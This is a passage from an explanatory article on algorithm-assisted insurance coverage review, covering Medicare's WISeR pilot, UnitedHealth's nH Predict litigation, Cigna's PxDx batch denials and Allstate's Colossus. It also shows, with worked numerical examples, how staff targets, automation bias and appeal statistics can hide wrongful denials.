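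The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in *JAMA* in October. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared electronic health records from 2024 to June 2026 in the six pilot states and the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain, the most common service in the pilot, fell 15% relative to trends elsewhere, and the other reviewed services fell about 20%.

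*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the unadjusted changes. The last column is the ratio of the two changes, so it differs slightly from the study's own estimates.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Pilot states relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | −7% | +14% | −18% |
| Other reviewed services | −22% | −4% | −19% |
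| Services CMS planned to review but did not | −2% | +5% | −7% |

The bottom row, which covers the services CMS postponed, is a check on whether review caused the drop. If something else had reduced procedures in the pilot states, these services should have fallen as well. The researchers found no statistically significant change in them, which supports review as the cause. This isn't conclusive, because the 7% gap, if real, would account for more than a third of the fall in the other rows. The postponed services also make up less than 1% of the spending that KFF examined.

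The reduction for injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the reduction for the other services shrank only from 21% to 18%. A delay could produce much of the pattern for injections without anyone losing care permanently. If review had delayed every injection by three weeks from January onward and stopped none, the first quarter would have lost three of its 13 weeks of injections, a drop of 23%. The second quarter would have lost three weeks at its end but gained three at its start from the first quarter's delayed injections, so it would have shown no drop.

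This is consistent with a bad launch or with doctors learning what to send, and Barnett thinks doctors "may be adapting rapidly". A steady delay can't explain the 18% reduction in the other services in the second quarter, but strict criteria, fee-driven refusals, or doctors no longer thinking the paperwork is worthwhile could. In Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), Neprash says the "key question" is whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, which the researchers can't yet answer.

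### Savings and the price of skin substitutes

Even savings are difficult to attribute to WISeR, because CMS cut the price of skin substitutes on the day the pilot began. KFF found that the services chosen for WISeR cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024. Skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of that, or 83%, though fewer than one in ten of the patients used them. Their average price per service had risen from $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200. On January 1, 2026, CMS replaced prices based largely on manufacturers' reports with a fixed rate of $127.28 per square centimetre for most uses, down from an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects the new rate, which applies in every state, to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

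Suppose one state spent $100 million a year on skin substitutes and $20 million on the other services, which is close to KFF's national proportions. A 90% cut in the price of skin substitutes would reduce the total to $30 million. If review then cut the use of every service by 20%, the total would fall to $24 million. A before-and-after comparison would show savings of $96 million, but only $6 million of that would come from review. At the old prices, the same reviews would have saved $24 million, so the savings credited to the firms also depend on which year's prices CMS uses.

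Comparing total spending across states helps only partly. Skin substitutes cost Medicare $143 per person in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma in 2024, compared with $310 nationally, so the price cut alone will make Oklahoma's spending fall faster than the country's. Counting procedures, as Neprash and Barnett did, removes the direct effect of price. But a clinic that made a large profit at $1,470 may stop offering the product at $127, which would look like a reduction in use. Hanson adds that the pilot covers skin substitutes only in some regions.

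KFF's figures allow a rough estimate of scale. The other services cost about $2 billion in 2024, and about a fifth of the patients who used WISeR services received them in the six pilot states, so spending in those states was probably about $400 million a year. A reduction of 15% to 20% would save $60 million to $80 million, before subtracting the firms' fees and the costs of substitute treatment and extra work in doctors' offices. By comparison, the price cut would save about $9 billion nationwide at 2024 volumes. KFF therefore expected the pilot to have a modest effect in its first year, but noted that its reach could grow if CMS adds services and states.

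The records released to EFF include eight pages of estimates of WISeR's potential impact from CMS's Office of the Actuary, which forecasts the cost of Medicare policies, but EFF's September summary does not give the figures. Even with those estimates, measuring what the pilot actually saved requires claims from 2026 and a way to separate out the effect of the price cut.

### GAO's decision and the votes in Congress

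The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considered whether CMS had launched the pilot lawfully. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. CMS's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), never sent them the notice that set up WISeR. HHS told GAO that the notice was guidance and that the Act therefore did not cover it.

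GAO rejected that argument, as it had in earlier cases. In decision B-337994 of May 12, published as *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), it concluded that the notice was a rule. CMS had stressed that the pilot left coverage and documentation requirements unchanged. GAO replied that new review procedures could still affect which claims Medicare pays, and therefore substantially affected the rights of doctors and patients. The decision concerned how CMS made the rule, so it did not address whether the firms' refusals were accurate.

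The Act also lets Congress cancel a rule by passing a resolution of disapproval. Senator Ron Wyden introduced one against WISeR, with support from 20 other Democrats and Bernie Sanders, according to Common Dreams. On July 16, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking it up. The vote followed party lines, according to *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

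Opposition in the House has been less partisan. The Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding for WISeR in September 2025, but Congress left it out of the spending law that the president signed in February 2026. In June the committee approved another ban, which would also cover any similar programme in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that kept the pilot running.

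CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031 and may extend it. EFF released a June 2025 planning document that lists possible additions, including air ambulances, cancer treatment, MRI scans and drugs without publicly available coverage criteria. A delay of several weeks would be far more dangerous for some of these than for a quarterly back injection. If the criteria for a drug are secret, doctors and patients cannot tell whether a denial was wrongful.

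The stopgap funding expires on December 11, 2026, so the pilot's opponents will have another chance to attach a ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, and a House Democratic task force on healthcare costs has already recommended ending the programme, according to Levin-Scherz.

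## Performance targets for claims staff

The technology firms in WISeR earn a fee for each refusal that stands. Most people who review claims and coverage requests earn a salary, so their employer's objective influences them mainly through the measures supervisors use to judge their work.

One such measure is a forecast. Software might predict that a patient with a broken hip will need 20 days in a nursing facility, which helps the family plan when to fit a grab rail at home and helps the facility schedule therapy. If the patient stays 26 days, the forecast was wrong but nobody is worse off. If a supervisor scores staff on how closely stays match the forecast, however, the six extra days count against whoever approved them. Staff then have a reason to approve stays that match the forecast, even though the software has not changed.

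In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and the families of deceased patients accuse UnitedHealth of using its nH Predict software in this way. The lawsuit has produced sworn descriptions of the tool, but the court has not ruled on how the company used it.

### What nH Predict forecasts and who can deny care

The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth reviews post-acute care (care after a hospital stay). It began doing this for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans in July 2019, before UnitedHealth bought it in May 2020.

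The complaint alleges that nH Predict compares a patient's age, diagnosis, physical abilities and living arrangements with 6 million records of other patients, according to ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023). The company lists cognition, mobility and the ability to perform daily activities, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

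The fullest description of the output comes from Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations. Her sworn declaration accompanies UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). For a patient in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, nH Predict estimates:

- the length of the stay and the intensity of therapy
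- how much function the patient is likely to regain
- the risk of a return to hospital
- how much help the patient will need after leaving
- where similar patients went when they were discharged.

Facilities, patients, families and naviHealth's staff receive this information. Druga and a senior medical director also state in their declarations who can decide what.

| Staff | Approximate number | May approve | May deny | Use of nH Predict, according to naviHealth |
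|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-authorization reviewers (nurses and therapists) | 460 | Yes | No | Until May 2023, ran a report when referring a request to a physician |
| Care coordinators (nurses and therapists) | 1,500 | Yes | No | Plan discharges and help set the dates for reviewing a stay |
| Medical directors (physicians) | 122 | Yes | Yes | None when denying care |

Medicare covers a stay in a nursing facility if the patient needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only as an inpatient there, regardless of the stay's predicted length. UnitedHealth says its physicians have never relied on nH Predict to deny a request. But for almost four years, reviewers ran an nH Predict report at the point when a denial became possible, and Druga does not explain what the report was for.

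### The alleged 1% target

The best-known evidence about staff targets is a November 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. They reported that naviHealth had set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, down from 3% the year before. Former employees told STAT that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

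The plaintiffs, who sued on the day the investigation appeared, allege more broadly that UnitedHealth calls the tool's outputs "recommendations" but does not let employees deviate from them, and disciplines or fires those who do (*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, 2026). UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). No court has yet decided whether managers enforced such a target, or whether it led them to cut off care that Medicare should have covered.

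A 1% margin on a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a coordinator who had to meet it for every patient would have to end coverage on the predicted day.

### Why an accurate average still fails slower patients

In this hypothetical example, the software predicts 20 days for each of 100 patients it cannot distinguish. Their actual needs differ for reasons the records don't capture. The table shows what happens if the payer stops covering everyone by day 20.

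| Patients | Days of skilled care needed | Days covered | Days lost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 who recover quickly | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 40 who recover at the average pace | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 who recover slowly | 26 | 20 | 6 |
| **Average of all 100** | **20** | **18.2** | **1.8** |

The forecast is exactly right on average, but the slow patients lose a total of 180 days of covered care. The errors don't cancel out, because a patient who goes home early can't give her unused days to someone who is still learning to walk. If the payer later trained the model on these shortened stays, its forecast for similar patients would fall to 18.2 days.

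More information would improve the software's forecasts. If its data showed which of the slow patients had dementia, for example, it could predict longer stays for them. But some variation always remains, and a patient's progress on day 20 is better evidence of what she needs on day 21 than a forecast made the day she arrived.

A manager could instead apply the target to a coordinator's average, so that quick recoveries offset slow ones. This is less harsh, but chance then strongly affects the result. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients drawn at random from this population and ends every stay on exactly the right day. The average stay will be within 1% of the forecast only about 11% of the time, and it will be too long by more than 1% about 44% of the time. Even with 400 patients, the same coordinator would exceed the margin about one time in five. The coordinator would need about 2,000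 patients for the average to fall within 1% of the forecast 95% of the time.

A 1% margin is reasonable for checking a model against thousands of stays, but it is a poor way to judge one employee. A coordinator who happened to have several patients who recovered slowly would have to explain the overrun or cut days from other patients' stays.

### How staff who cannot deny care can affect denials

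UnitedHealth defends nH Predict as a planning aid. A coordinator who knows roughly when a patient will leave can order safety equipment or arrange home care in time to avoid delaying the discharge. The company says that only physicians deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and do not rely on the tool. It also agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

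UnitedHealth Group objected to producing the performance measures for care coordinators. It argued that because coordinators can't deny care, their measures could not show that physicians had relied on nH Predict. The company may be right about reliance, but it overlooks how cases reach physicians. The coordinator sets the review date, collects the facility's records, and then either approves more days or refers the case to a physician.

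Suppose 1,000 patients still qualify for care on their predicted discharge date, and physicians wrongly end coverage for 10% of those referred to them. If coordinators refer 100 of these patients, there will be ten wrongful denials, compared with 60 if a target leads them to refer 600. The physicians' error rate is the same in both cases, and the result doesn't depend on their having seen a forecast. UnitedHealth could therefore be telling the truth about its physicians even if a staff target had caused 50 more wrongful denials. EviCore's adjustable cut-off worked similarly, by changing how many requests reached the people who could refuse them.

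A coordinator can also shorten a stay without a denial by encouraging a family to agree to an earlier discharge. Some of these discharges are good for the patient and others may not be, but a denial rate would not include either kind.

The company's records could help test this explanation. If coordinators were working to a target, referrals should cluster around the predicted discharge date. Some clustering would be expected even without a target, since coordinators use the forecast to schedule reviews. But if the clustering became sharper after managers cut the margin from 3% to 1%, with no change in the patients or the review schedule, it would be much harder to explain without the target.

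### The Senate's figures on denials

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides the strongest public evidence of a change in denials. It uses internal data and documents that the staff obtained from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Its denial rates are for prior authorization of post-acute care, which includes care in nursing facilities, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals.

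| Insurer | Change in denials | Automation or outside review |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | Denial rate rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 10.9% in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022 | naviHealth's reviews and nH Predict, from July 2019 |
| Humana | Denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose 54% between 2020 and 2022 | Also used naviHealth |
| CVS, which owns Aetna | Denial rate fairly stable, but requests subject to review rose 57.5% between 2019 and 2022 | AI programme to reduce spending on nursing facilities, from 2021 |

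In 2022, UnitedHealth and CVS denied requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall denial rates, and Humana denied them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

The clearest evidence that savings were an objective comes from CVS's documents. The company calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It expected its AI programme for nursing facilities to save about $4 million a year. Within months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years, or about $26 million a year. These figures do not establish that the care CVS expected to avoid was necessary.

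The subcommittee's comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the denials. UnitedHealth's denial rate rose after it adopted nH Predict, but naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived in the same month as the software. If naviHealth's reviewers were stricter than the people they replaced, the rate would have risen even without the software. The 2019 figure is also an imperfect baseline, because it includes six months of naviHealth's reviews.

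The rates also include rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. Druga says naviHealth uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, so the tool can't directly explain denials at those hospitals. More relevant is the subcommittee's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. But that rate is for prior authorization, which determines whether a patient is admitted, while the alleged 1% target concerned how long patients stayed. A coordinator could shorten hundreds of stays without changing the denial rate.

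CVS adopted AI without a large rise in its denial rate, so automation doesn't always make a payer refuse a larger share of requests. But members can still face more denials when the rate is stable. CVS received 57.5% more requests over the period, while the number of people in its plans grew by about 40%. At the same denial rate, denials per member would have risen by about 12%.

The mix of patients and requests may also have changed, especially during the pandemic. Separating these causes would require monthly denial rates for similar patients before and after each change in software, staff and targets.

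### The case so far

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped covering patients' care after similar lengths of time: about 19 days for Gene Lokken, 14 for Glennette Kell and eight for Darlene Buckner. The company admits that Lokken was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies wrongdoing. A common forecast could explain the similar lengths, but patients with similar injuries would often need similar stays anyway, and lawyers choose which patients to name in a lawsuit.

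The most widely repeated claim in the case is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The Hospitalist explains that the figure is the share of reviewed denials that were reversed, and that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. For every 1,000 denials, that would mean about two appeals and fewer than two reversals, which is little evidence about the other 998 denials. The reversals also apply to coverage decisions, whereas an error rate for nH Predict would compare its predicted stays with the care patients needed. The claim was still circulating as breaking news in September 2026 (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

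In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining two are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. They depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. This is a narrower issue than whether the forecasts were accurate or the denials were correct. If the evidence shows that physicians exercised their own judgement in every denial, UnitedHealth might win even if a target had influenced which cases they saw. The litigation over Cigna's PxDx, software that prepared claims for physicians to deny in batches, also concerns who really makes a decision.

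A ruling on March 9, 2026 gave the plaintiffs access to evidence about staff incentives. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce:

- performance, pay and disciplinary records, back to November 2017, for care coordinators and for medical directors who make post-acute recommendations
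- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- any savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth
- records of how the company's internal AI review board oversaw the tool.

UnitedHealth had wanted to exclude records from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins disagreed because the plaintiffs need earlier records to see whether incentives, discipline and denials changed then. But she did not require the company to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules. She also refused requests about rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where the plaintiffs had no evidence that the company used nH Predict. She left open whether nH Predict decides coverage, which the parties can argue later.

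ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* reports that the company must identify the staff involved in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. Their testimony may matter more than personnel files. A UnitedHealth human-resources director stated under oath that those files generally leave out managers' notes, and that the code for a dismissal might be only "involuntary". The file of a coordinator dismissed for missing a length-of-stay target could therefore omit that reason, so scorecards and bonus plans would be better evidence.

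UnitedHealth received an extension until April 29 to produce the documents, according to Hilton, in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. By August 10, neither side had questioned a witness under oath about the facts, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). In the motion, UnitedHealth responded to a new theory that it had obtained inflated payment rates from CMS by misstating its costs. It wanted to add the defence that courts can't use a contract claim to second-guess rates a regulator has approved.

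Elkins allowed the amendment on September 1. In the *Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. Under the timetable set in May by the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may well be postponed. In a separate class action, *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses Humana of using nH Predict to override doctors.

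### Allstate and Colossus

Car insurers faced a similar problem well before nH Predict. When a driver injures someone, the driver's insurer has to put a value on the injury, including the pain, for which there is no bill. Allstate and many other insurers used a program called Colossus to do this. An adjuster entered the injuries, treatment and lasting effects, and the program applied thousands of rules to score their severity and suggest a settlement range.

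Colossus needed local prices to turn severity into dollars. Insurers supplied them by "tuning" the program, using past settlements or the values that experienced adjusters gave to sample claims. The choice of claims could change these prices substantially. Suppose an insurer has settled ten similar neck injuries, eight for $10,000 and two for $40,000. The average is $16,000. If the insurer leaves out the two expensive cases as unusual, the average falls to $10,000, and an adjuster who offers $16,000 appears to be overpaying by 60%.

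In *Low Ball*, a 2012 report for the Consumer Federation of America, Mark Romano and Robert Hunter argued that insurers could exclude high settlements when tuning the Colossus program, or reduce its values by a percentage, and then press adjusters to settle within the resulting range. Romano had inside knowledge from working on Colossus at Allstate, but the federation is an advocacy group that was campaigning for tighter regulation. The report focuses more on what insurers could do than on how often they did it.

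State regulators examined Allstate's use of Colossus and settled with the company in October 2010. Allstate paid $10 million and agreed to adopt a uniform method for choosing the claims used to tune the program, to strengthen its management oversight and internal audits, and to tell claimants that it might use Colossus. The regulators criticized inconsistent management of the program but did not announce a finding that Allstate had systematically underpaid claims.

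Colossus and nH Predict both estimate what is typical, and critics say that managers turned those estimates into limits. An adjuster settling an unusually painful injury, or a coordinator with a patient who is recovering unusually slowly, can in theory depart from the estimate, but has to justify it to a supervisor who may be counting how often staff do this.

The 2010 settlement focused on how Allstate set the estimate. Better tuning would not protect the patients who recovered slowly in the earlier example, because their forecast was already right on average. Health insurers have an advantage here because a clinician can reread a nursing-home file and judge whether the patient still met Medicare's criteria on the day coverage ended, whereas neck pain has no correct price to look up. A payer could score its coordinators on the results of such reviews instead of on length of stay.

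## What clinician review and appeals can correct

Payers usually defend their review systems by pointing out that a clinician signs every denial and that patients can appeal. Either safeguard can correct a wrongful denial, even if the payer gave its software a bad objective. How many wrongful denials they correct depends on what the clinician does before signing and how many patients appeal.

### Cigna's batch denials

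Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, has used a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) for more than a decade. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum described it in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test or procedure acceptable. If a claim's diagnosis is not on the list, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off on it. Former Cigna doctors said they signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said 50 denials took about ten seconds.

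Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. That comes to about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for more than 70 doctors.

PxDx saved money partly because nobody spent that time. Former executives said a conventional denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests cost no more than that, so Cigna used to pay for them without review. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that Cigna would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Conventional reviews of those claims would have cost more than they saved.

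Denying claims in batches can be acceptable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the doctor's office has coded the diagnosis correctly, the patient's file may add nothing. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said it was meant to stop payment for unneeded or even harmful care. The risk is that a claim's code is incomplete or the list of covered diagnoses is wrong.

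Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and the company paid. The second doctor had cited the records but applied an unreasonable condition to them, so more time would not necessarily have changed the decision.

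Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care, because the review happens after the service. In its answer to a lawsuit by members, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company also disputed the 1.2-second figure. It said its doctors check the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim before they approve a denial. That list does not include medical records, so part of the dispute is whether comparing codes with a policy counts as medical review.

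In March 2025 a federal court in California dismissed the members' claim for unpaid benefits. According to Cigna's summary, they could not identify anything in their plans that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. The court let three of the six plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna breached its duty to act in members' interests, and two of them with a claim under California's unfair competition law. One of the three left the case in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the same filing, the parties proposed arguing until March 2027 over whether the remaining two can represent other members. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

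### How a recommendation changes a clinician's decision

A clinician who does read the file may still lean towards the software's answer, a tendency called automation bias. The best experiments on it come from medical diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice on every case, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI and could disregard the advice. The first group scored 84.9% on average, and the second scored 73.3%. No group worked without advice, so the experiment measures the harm from bad recommendations but not whether good ones help.

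In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by about three percentage points, while a model with a systematic bias lowered it by about 11. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly reduce this drop.

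Coverage reviewers can check the software against a written policy, which may make its mistakes easier to spot. But many work faster than the clinicians in these experiments and see many cases in a row that software has already marked as doubtful. The result for biased models is the most worrying for payers, because a model trained on past decisions can learn a misreading that its reviewers share.

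### What a meaningful review requires

Reviewers need enough time to read the records that could change the answer. They also need the authority to approve a request against the software's recommendation, and sometimes against the payer's guidelines. One Medicare Advantage insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the previous five years. Medicare's coverage rules contained no such limit, so a reviewer who carefully applied the insurer's guideline would still have wrongly refused the walker.

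Tying reviewers' pay to a speed target can encourage denials even if the target doesn't mention them. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. If that doctor had disagreed with the software on 1% of the claims and spent ten minutes on each of those, the disagreements would have taken another 200 hours. A speed target rewards agreement when agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes ten minutes. Reviewers' pay should therefore not depend on which answer they give or on how quickly they give the easier one.

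How often a payer's clinicians overrule the software's denials limits how many wrongful denials they can prevent. If the software recommends 1,000 denials, 130 of them wrongful, and the clinicians overrule 20, they prevent at most 20 of the 130, or about 15%. A high overrule rate suggests that the clinicians are making their own decisions, though it doesn't prove that those decisions are right. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, physicians in Texas reportedly reversed more than half of the initial refusals.

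### What appeal results leave unknown

Patients and providers appealed only 11.5% of the 4.1 million requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2024, according to KFF, which left about 3.6 million denials uncontested. The insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Both rates vary widely by company. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, while CVS's members appealed 19.9%. Centene reversed 95.5% of its appealed denials.

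KFF puts the 2025 overturn rate at 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 80.7% may not reflect a real change, because the newer figures cover only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers. The federal rule requires insurers to post these percentages but not the number of appeals, so readers often cannot tell how many reversals a percentage represents.

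An overturn rate covers only the denials that patients appeal, so a rate of 80% does not show that 80% of all denials were wrong. Suppose a payer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 110 and the payer reverses 88. Assume for now that every reversal corrects a mistake and every denial the payer upholds was right. Then 88 of the appealed denials were wrong and 22 were right, but the appeals provide no direct information about the other 890. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8.8%, if those 890 were all right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

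More generally, if patients appeal a share *a* of denials and the payer reverses a share *r* of those appeals, the wrongful share lies between

*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A different overturn rate shifts both limits but does not narrow the gap.

The next table applies the formula to several groups. The figures for nursing facilities come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a 2026 report by the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS). KFF summarizes the inspector general's findings for the other two kinds of post-hospital care.

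| Denied requests | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facilities | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |

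The overturn rate for nursing facilities is more than twice the rate for long-term care hospitals. But patients appealed the hospital denials twice as often, so the lower limits are closer together. Insurers reversed 17% of all nursing-facility denials and 13% of all hospital denials.

Even these ranges assume that every reversal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's public star rating. A plan might therefore reverse a denial it still believes was right. The inspector general has suggested, more charitably, that the prospect of outside review makes plans look more carefully at appeals. A payer can also uphold a wrongful denial, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's blood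 test.

The nursing-facility figures are troubling under any of these explanations. NaviHealth, which uses nH Predict, handled half of the requests in the inspector general's review, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials when patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, coverage after a denial depends almost entirely on whether someone appeals. Winning an appeal also takes time. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-hospital care by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

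### The inspector general's random sample

To find out how many unappealed denials were wrong, someone has to reread them. The HHS Office of Inspector General did this for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Its staff randomly sampled prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 remained after they removed ineligible cases. Coding experts checked each request against Medicare's rules, and doctors read the medical records when the answer depended on medical necessity.

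An estimated 13% of the 15 insurers' denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. The margin of sampling error is roughly five percentage points either way. The estimate amounts to about 1,600 wrongful denials in one week, or 85,000 a year at that rate.

Within three months, insurers had reversed about a quarter of the wrongful denials, mostly after an appeal. These reversals amounted to 3% of all denials. Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone had appealed, so the ones that still stood had not been appealed.

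The sample also suggests that some reversals do not correct a mistake. KFF's figures for 2019 imply that insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials on appeal, twice the inspector general's 3%. New documents could explain some of the difference, but KFF also counts partial and later reversals, and the sample is small.

Insurers' own clinical guidelines were a common cause of the wrongful denials. One insurer required an X-ray before it would approve an MRI of an injured hand, although Medicare had no such rule and the injury might not have shown on an X-ray. Other insurers asked for documents they already had. The inspector general also sampled denied claims for completed services and found that 18% of them met the rules. Most of these were denied because staff overlooked something or systems were programmed incorrectly. A programming error can repeat across many claims, and one may have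 affected 163 others.

The 13% may be an underestimate. The inspector general normally accepted a denial if the first doctor considered the service unnecessary, but a panel of three had to agree if the first doctor considered it necessary. The reviewers also saw the insurer's reasons, which could have swayed them. The figure is seven years old, and CMS has since tightened its rules on insurers' own guidelines. CMS audits a sample of denials at some insurers each year but, according to the inspector general, does not calculate a rate of inappropriate denials.

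### When uncontested denials count as correct

A payer that treats every uncontested denial as correct will overrate its accuracy. In the example with 1,000 denials and 88 reversals, it would report that 91.2% of its denials were right. If it then made appeals harder, so that only 55 patients appealed and 44 won, its reported accuracy would rise to 95.6% even though its decisions had not improved.

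The same assumption can distort a model that the payer retrains each year. Suppose 1,000 similar requests arrive every year, and 100 of them fail the criteria. The model at first correctly estimates that 10% fail. Reviewers deny all 100, but they also rely on the model's score and wrongly deny a percentage of the other 900 equal to its estimate. Patients get 10% of the wrongful denials reversed, and the payer labels every other denial as a request that failed.

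| Year | Model's estimate | Good requests denied | Reversed | Requests labelled as failing | Next year's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90 | 9 | 181 | 18% |
| 2 | 18% | 163 | 16 | 247 | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 222 | 22 | 300 | 30% |

The estimate keeps rising until it levels off at about 53%, although the true share stays at 10%. If patients got half of the wrongful denials reversed, the estimate would level off at 18%. Real reviewers would not follow a score so mechanically, and a payer might notice the trend. But the payer's usual check, comparing the model with recorded outcomes, would not reveal the problem, because the outcomes contain the same mistakes.

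### Rereading a random sample blind

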